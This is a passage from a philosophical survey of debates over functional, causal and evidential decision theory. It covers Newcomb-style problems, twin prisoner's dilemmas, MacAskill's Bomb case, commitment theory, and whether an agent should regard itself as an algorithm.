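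Topper also tested the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent could expect 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, and the FDT agents quickly came to dominate. An FDT agent leaves the smaller prize behind only if the predictor's accuracy is above H/(2H − L), where H is the larger prize and L is the smaller. Otherwise she takes both boxes and has no advantage over a CDT agent. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly came to dominate in three of six runs.

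These results support the claim that agents who follow FDT can spread among agents who follow CDT if others can read an agent's dispositions and treat her accordingly. They are much weaker evidence about what an agent is. An agent's type in the simulation fixes both the rule she follows and what her offspring inherit, so agents who share an algorithm also share the equivalent of a gene. Genetic decision theorists who cooperated with their own type would have done just as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

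Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity. An EDT agent would also have cooperated with apparent members of her own type, since her cooperating is evidence that they will too. So the prisoner's dilemma runs cannot show that the FDT agents won because they regarded themselves as algorithms. FDT and EDT agents would choose differently in the transparent boxes problem, but only because an EDT agent updates on what she sees in the boxes.

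Evolution could also produce cooperative agents by changing what they care about. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about other people, at least for a world like ours. If each twin valued the other's money as much as her own, cooperating would be worth $2,000,000 to her if the other cooperated and $1,001,000 if the other defected. Defecting would be worth $1,001,000 and $2,000 in the same two cases. She would cooperate whatever she expected her twin to do, without following FDT or thinking that she and her twin were one agent.

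A fourth commenter on Kollin's post read FDT as a theory for groups, with CDT and EDT as theories for their individual members. On this reading, a prisoner who cares about her family cooperates and one who cares only about herself defects. But FDT doesn't always recommend what is best for the group. Suppose an agent knows that her opponent runs a different algorithm and will defect. Cooperating would give the pair a total of $1,001,000 instead of $2,000, so someone who cared equally about both players would cooperate. An FDT agent would defect, because cooperating would cost her $1,000.

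The same commenter objected that algorithms are mathematical objects and cannot cause anything, so a decision theory should deal only with physical things, such as the brains that carry the algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that an abstract function has no physical effects, since subjunctive dependence does not have to be causal. The objection is more serious for the view that the agent is the algorithm, which is how Kollin describes the algorithmic ontology. A defender of that view has to explain how something abstract can make a choice.

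### The search for a neutral score

In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that we have no agreed way to tell, even in a single problem, whether one decision theory does better than another. He thinks settling on a measure is probably as hard as settling on a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT does better if we compare how well one-boxers and two-boxers tend to do, while CDT does better if we compare the two acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed.

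Kollin cites this argument but keeps it apart from his own. Oesterheld's problem would remain even if everyone agreed on what an agent is.

A defender of FDT disputed the point with Kollin in another online discussion, saying that the utilities stated in a problem are a clear measure of performance. He proposed an experiment in which 1,000 people play the termite case, half of them with infested houses, and predicted that EDT would visibly lose. If the predictor is perfect and all 1,000 would pay on receiving a letter, the 500 with termites would get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each, and the 500 with sound houses would get one and pay $1,000 each. Their average loss would be $500,500. If all 1,000 would refuse, the average loss would be $500,000, which is $500 less. But among people who have received a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, and an EDT agent who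 has received one will say that this second comparison is the relevant one. Both sides would get the same figures from the experiment, but it would not show whether to average over all 1,000 people or only those who received a letter.

Demski, one of the researchers in the MIRI exchange, prefers to average from the start of the problem. In replies to a critique of FDT by the philosopher William MacAskill, he proposed judging a policy by its expected utility given the agent's beliefs before she observes anything. MacAskill had objected that, under this standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should choose avocado even after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, judged in advance, is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. The standard differs from ordinary updating only in special cases, such as the transparent boxes.

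Demski's standard is clear enough to apply, but a CDT or EDT agent has no obvious reason to accept it. He says that the theories have different notions of a decision problem, because once an agent has updated, her prior beliefs still matter in FDT but not in CDT or EDT. That supports Kollin's view that the theories are not answers to the same problem, though the difference Demski describes comes from updating.

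In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue more generally that we cannot choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because what it means to perform better under uncertainty is part of the dispute. They accept that it is bad to take a series of actions one is certain will leave one worse off than some alternative, but many theories can meet that requirement.

CDT may fail even there. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss. A guaranteed loss is harder to explain away than a low average, because people can recognize it without agreeing on probabilities. However, DiGiovanni and Clifton mention time-slice rationality, the view that a person at one time and the same person later are different decision-makers. On that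 view, a loss spread over several choices need not show that any one of them was irrational. The argument from guaranteed loss therefore also depends on an account of what counts as one agent, here over time rather than across copies.

### Choosing a procedure for later problems

Another of Demski's arguments does not need a neutral score. MacAskill claimed that CDT and EDT can each be called optimal by their own standards, just as FDT can. Demski replied that a CDT or EDT agent who could choose which procedure to use in later problems would choose FDT over her own theory in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT.

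Suppose a CDT agent learns that she will face Newcomb's problem next month and that the predictor will examine her next week. Her choice of decision procedure today will affect the prediction, so she can evaluate that choice causally. She calculates an expected value of $11,000 for keeping CDT and $990,000 for switching to FDT. Similarly, an EDT agent who has not yet received a termite letter, and who thinks there is a 50% chance that her house is infested, would save $500 on average by adopting a procedure that refuses to pay. Both agents reach these conclusions by their own theories' methods, so neither is being judged by a rival theory's standard.

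But a CDT agent would not adopt FDT for every problem. If the predictor examined her last week, nothing she does to herself today can change the prediction, so she has no causal reason to become someone who takes one box. Under the procedure she would choose, which some writers call Son-of-CDT, she takes one box if the prediction is made after she modifies herself and otherwise takes both. She still ignores any correlations that existed before the change.

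This limit matters most in the twins' case. If a CDT agent changes her procedure before someone copies her, the copy inherits the change, so she has reason to choose a procedure that cooperates with it. If her twin is already in the other room, changing herself doesn't affect the twin, so her new procedure will still defect. The argument therefore gives her no reason to cooperate in the case Kollin uses to isolate ontology. Where it does give her a reason to switch, she can accept it and still regard herself as a physical object, because her choice of procedure is an ordinary cause of what happens later.

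### What money can measure

People who disagree about what an agent is can still agree on physical facts and payouts. If pairs of FDT agents and pairs of CDT agents faced the twins' case, a physicalist and someone who thinks agents are algorithms could agree on how much everyone won. That comparison is useful to anyone who can influence both twins. For example, a mother who wanted her identical twins to do well in such dilemmas would have good reason to teach them both FDT. Kollin goes too far if he means that she can learn nothing from comparing the theories' winnings.

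A twin already in her room wants to know what she would get by cooperating instead of defecting. She cannot learn this from the FDT pairs, because both members of those pairs differ from her and her twin. The answer depends on whether her choice also determines her twin's, and running more pairs through the experiment would not show whether it does.

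## Whether the dispute is about the question asked or about the agent

Other critics of FDT also find it odd to compare it directly with CDT, but for a different reason. They think CDT and EDT are about which act is rational now, whereas FDT is about which algorithm, disposition or commitment to have. If so, CDT and FDT could both be correct. Kollin thinks all three theories are about what an agent should do, and that FDT's recommendations differ because it has a different account of who that agent is.

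### Which algorithm to have

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran stated the critics' view in an online comment in 2026. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm sometimes doesn't output the rational act, even though we expect it to. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging it by whether it follows the rules that have the best consequences.

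Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains that a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem considers what would happen if she took both boxes, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended taking both, which would affect every FDT agent who ever faced the problem. He accepts that an engineer might reasonably ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most utility over its lifetime, and might build one that refuses to pay blackmailers because they would then tend to leave it alone. But he thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received a threat, can avoid ruin by paying $1, and will never face blackmail again. He calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

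He also doubts that FDT gives the engineer the right answer. An engineer would consider only the effects of the agent's own dispositions, but an FDT agent also considers what her choice implies about other people who follow FDT, such as her father in Procreation.

Schwarz considers another reading, on which an FDT agent follows CDT but has unusual beliefs about what would happen if she acted differently. This is close to Kollin's classification. Schwarz rejects this reading because of cases involving blackmail. Refusing looks good to an FDT agent because people who refuse rarely receive threats. She is therefore imagining a situation in which she has received no threat, which cannot be what would happen if she refused one. Kollin could answer that the agent is choosing a policy, since someone can have a policy of refusing without ever receiving a threat.

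William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) explains the difference between the two questions by separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows advice such as not bringing out her queen too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to follow simple rules like "almost never lie". MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the procedure that gets an agent the most utility over her life, and that they judge each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts directly, so he concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game".

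He adds that if FDT is meant to be the best procedure, it probably isn't. The best procedure depends on the world, and a parent would not want her child to follow FDT in a place where people burned its followers at the stake. No human brain could carry out the calculations for FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, so people do better with rough rules.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which uses causal consequences to judge acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can imply both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be. Being cooperative benefits a player if, for example, she will play repeatedly or others can tell what she is like.

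But like Son-of-CDT, global CDT gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a twin who already exists. FDT still recommends cooperating, so the two theories differ about the act itself.

### Bomb and commitment theory

MacAskill also argues that FDT fails as a theory of acts, using a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. She can see a bomb in Left, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right and put nothing there if the prediction was Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and wrote a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends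 Left.

FDT recommends Left because it evaluates policies in advance. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing L dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb will find a bomb there only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss is L ÷ 10²⁴ dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Right loses $100. The first policy is better as long as L is below 10²⁶. But once the agent has seen the bomb, she will burn to death if she takes Left and lose only $100 if she takes Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the option with the best outcome when the agent is certain of the outcomes, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

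Demski replied that MacAskill's description of Bomb starts too late. Demski thinks that someone who states a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it, called a construction, and should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, that includes all the cases in which the agent finds Left empty. This explains why an FDT agent takes Left, but MacAskill is asking what she should do when she is one of the few who see a bomb.

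Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb would then have no disadvantage when judged in advance, and even an updateless agent would adopt it.

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) removes this ambiguity in a version called Bomb*. The predictor, Omega, now predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, which would leave her with hours of cleaning.

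Schmied uses the case to argue that FDT's defenders have been working on something other than decision theory. Most people agree that someone who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. Schmied generalizes this into a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made this commitment sees the bomb and asks what her earlier self would have chosen when comparing a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death with near-certain hours of cleaning. If her earlier self would have accepted the risk, the agent takes Left and dies, out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied claims that commitment theory gives the same advice as FDT without implying that such acts are rational. On his view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how to make our future selves act irrationally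 when that is useful.

One reader replied that he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour such a commitment, but would break it if keeping it meant burning to death. Schmied regards it as an empirical question whether people could keep the commitment in such an extreme case. Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better account on which we should always do what is rational.

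Commitment theory also doesn't explain why FDT agents cooperate with their twins. Schmied says it covers only updating, and that an agent still needs a separate account of how her choice relates to the choices of people who reason like her. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who made the great commitment would become Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent. Schmied replied that the difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. That may be true of most people, but a twin who already reasons as the agent does is an exception.

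### Yudkowsky's view that there is one question

Yudkowsky denies that FDT is about which algorithm to have. He said so in a comment on a January 2020 LessWrong post, which defended FDT by saying that decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, not what choices she should make. He thinks causal, evidential and "logical" decision theorists (the last being his name for a group that includes followers of FDT) are all trying to say which way of deciding is rational, and they give different answers.

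Kollin separates this from the question of which decision algorithm would be most useful to have. CDT agents believe CDT is rational, but would often find Son-of-CDT more useful. Likewise, suppose a being called Alpha reads people's source code and rewards only those who pick the alphabetically first option because it comes first. An FDT agent would agree that this algorithm is the most useful one to have when facing Alpha, but would still consider it irrational. If FDT were simply a theory of which algorithm is best to have, it would imply that agents facing Alpha should use the alphabetical one.

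Yudkowsky adds that an FDT agent determines what her algorithm outputs when she chooses, but doesn't change the algorithm. In his example, Omega offers an agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now, and someone else will pay her $1,000 to keep it still. An FDT agent raises her hand, believing that she is determining what was already true a minute ago without altering it. A CDT agent keeps her hand still, unless she had the chance to modify herself before that minute began. Both agents face the same decision, whether to raise a hand, and they answer it differently.

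He made the same correction to Easwaran, and the formula for FDT supports him.

If Yudkowsky is right, the theories can be compared because they give rival answers to the same question. Kollin can agree that they share a question but insist that they disagree about who is choosing. The hand-raising case is harder for him than the twins' case because it involves only one body and no copy, so the disagreement isn't about whether "you" includes someone else. He could say that an algorithm, unlike a body, doesn't exist at a particular time, so its output can settle a fact about the past.

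### What the agent controls

Kollin has good evidence that FDT's developers were thinking about what an agent is. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant says that most decision theorists haven't really considered the ontology on which "I am an algorithm", and that he reads the FDT paper mainly as an attempt to persuade them to adopt it. Bensinger agrees that this was the paper's main subject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it odd that a person could write on whiteboards light-years away by controlling her copies. Nate Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), published three weeks after Kollin's post, made a similar point to Garrabrant's in reply. Soares thought the oddness came from using "you" to mean a single physical instantiation of an algorithm.

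Bensinger describes FDT more broadly than Kollin does. He says FDT agents were meant to regard themselves as algorithms and be updateless, leaving open whether they should condition or intervene. By this definition, updateless algorithmic EDT is a form of FDT. Kollin's narrower classification follows the formula in the paper, which used interventions because they seemed easier to explain to philosophers. Soares recalled that Wei Dai declined to co-author it partly because he hoped to base the theory on conditioning.

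Carlsmith suggested that the question about ontology might be whether an agent evaluates her algorithm or something else, such as her act. Demski replied that there is no point in evaluating alternatives to your algorithm, because "You can't change your whole algorithm". In Demski's view, an agent controls her policy instead.

He suggested replacing the choice between algorithm and physical object with three possibilities.

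| What the agent takes herself to be | What she evaluates |
|---|---|
| One instance | An act by that instance |
| All her instances | The same act by all of them |
| A policy | What to do after every possible observation |

An agent need only regard herself as all her instances to cooperate with her twin, or to take one box when the predictor has simulated her. The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder, because the prediction depends on what she would do if she saw a full box, even if she never sees one. Demski says that someone who thinks about instances but not policies may get the ordinary problem right but be confused by this version, and he recalls that this was once common on LessWrong. An agent can also evaluate policies without being updateless. In counterfactual mugging, she could evaluate whole policies using her knowledge that the coin landed tails, and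 she would still refuse to pay.

Kollin's algorithmic ontology covers both of Demski's alternatives to a single instance, but his argument about the twins depends only on the claim that an agent chooses for all her instances. That claim is more modest than saying that she is an abstract algorithm, and it doesn't require explaining how something abstract can make a choice.

But Demski's division doesn't determine who counts as an instance. Nick Beckstead, the other philosopher in the exchange, asked how a voter in a presidential election could estimate how many votes she controls besides her own. Demski said he would look at how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, which is EDT's method. This fits Kollin's view that an agent cannot work out from ontology alone what to do about people who are merely similar to her.

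### Reasons for regarding oneself as an algorithm

Demski also said that almost everyone who had thought much about it agreed that you control the policy of agents sufficiently like you. In July 2024, DiGiovanni quoted this remark and asked for an argument for it. He shares the intuition that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself, but doesn't think this intuition supports the algorithmic ontology. An EDT agent who regards herself as a physical object would cooperate too.

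Wei Dai answered that the algorithmic ontology seemed to be the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its own source code, S, could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from the statement "S outputs X". Wei Dai did not see how to give a similar definition for a physical agent, since even a superintelligent AI could not know every detail of itself as a physical system.

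This is the kind of independent reason Kollin asks for. But Wei Dai said he was somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic approach because people don't know their own source code. DiGiovanni suggested that "decision" may just be a vague concept. A physicalist who follows EDT can ask what she expects to happen given that her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X.

The definition also has a logical problem. S has only one output, so for any other X the statement "S outputs X" is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. Wei Dai allowed for this by saying that the definition would work only after people had solved various open problems. Schwarz makes the same objection to FDT, arguing that an agent who reasoned as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction could conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty,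 and also that it would contain $1,000,000, or a round square. He asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

Other commenters offered DiGiovanni different arguments. One said the algorithmic ontology is more general because algorithms can simulate anything physical. But a physicalist can accept that an algorithm could simulate her without believing that she is one. The same commenter argued that an infinite universe must contain exact copies of everyone, because the atoms in a human body can be arranged in only a limited number of ways. Even if such copies exist, it remains an open question whether a person's copies are her.

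DiGiovanni thinks it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to describe physical processes. An example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* supports this view. A foreign calculator works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its users read the sign as we do, it calculates the negative of each answer, but if they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. The physical process is the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that the algorithm it runs depends on how we interpret it. If he is right, the same applies to a predictor who simulates an agent, and an FDT agent should take one box on one interpretation and two on another.

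A looser standard for when two processes run the same algorithm would create another problem. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, so the agent would have to treat the economy as depending on which boxes she takes. Demski replied that other theories have trouble here too, since EDT runs into serious problems with agents who are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. Even so, a CDT agent can choose between boxes without knowing whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

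MacAskill also objects to FDT's advice when a predictor doesn't use the agent's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could rely on the agent's nationality, and FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes, as in the eye colour case. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The result is less surprising if FDT is a view about who the agent is, since a predictor who only looks up the agent's nationality is not another instance of the agent.

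### Whether FDT needs metaphysics

On 20 July 2026, soon after proposing commitment theory, Schmied argued in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that FDT makes no sense without claims about what exists. He imagines an AI that receives a blackmail threat as soon as it is created. Blackmailers tend to avoid agents who refuse to pay, but that is only a reason to become such an agent before any threat arrives, and the AI had no chance to do so.

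Schmied sees three ways to justify refusing now. There may be other branches of reality in which the AI's refusal prevents the threat. Refusing may make the reality in which it received the threat impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or the AI may be the abstract computation that determines whether anyone makes the threat. Schmied is sympathetic to these ideas, and in the introduction to his series *Decision theory and metaphysics* he promises to argue that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. He complains that FDT's defenders usually leave this metaphysics unstated. He quotes Garrabrant and Bensinger on the purpose of the FDT paper, and asks why the paper discusses only decision theory if it was meant to get people to identify with their algorithms.

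Schmied agrees with Kollin that a metaphysical disagreement lies behind the dispute, but he locates it differently. He mostly uses "FDT" to mean updatelessness, which Kollin regards as a matter for decision theory. If an agent needs to believe in other branches of reality to justify ignoring what she has observed, then the dispute about updating would still be partly metaphysical after we settled what an agent is, whereas Kollin expects it to be purely decision-theoretic.

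Wei Dai replied that *Towards a New Decision Theory* had stated its metaphysics explicitly. It described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and suggested assuming by default that all such structures might physically exist. If every possible world exists, an agent has a reason to keep caring about worlds that her observations seem to rule out. But Wei Dai said it seems to make no sense to think that impossible worlds also exist. This matters for FDT because it requires an agent to consider logical impossibilities.

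Another commenter under Schmied's post denied that FDT requires unusual beliefs about what exists, and said an agent need only think that an act is good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for an AI that has already received the threat, since refusing will leave it worse off. The commenter answered that refusing has the best results when the AI changes its strategy in its model of the world and works out what follows. This shows that an agent can refuse without believing in other realities. But a CDT agent also has a model, in which she changes only her act, and the commenter gave her no reason to change her whole strategy instead.
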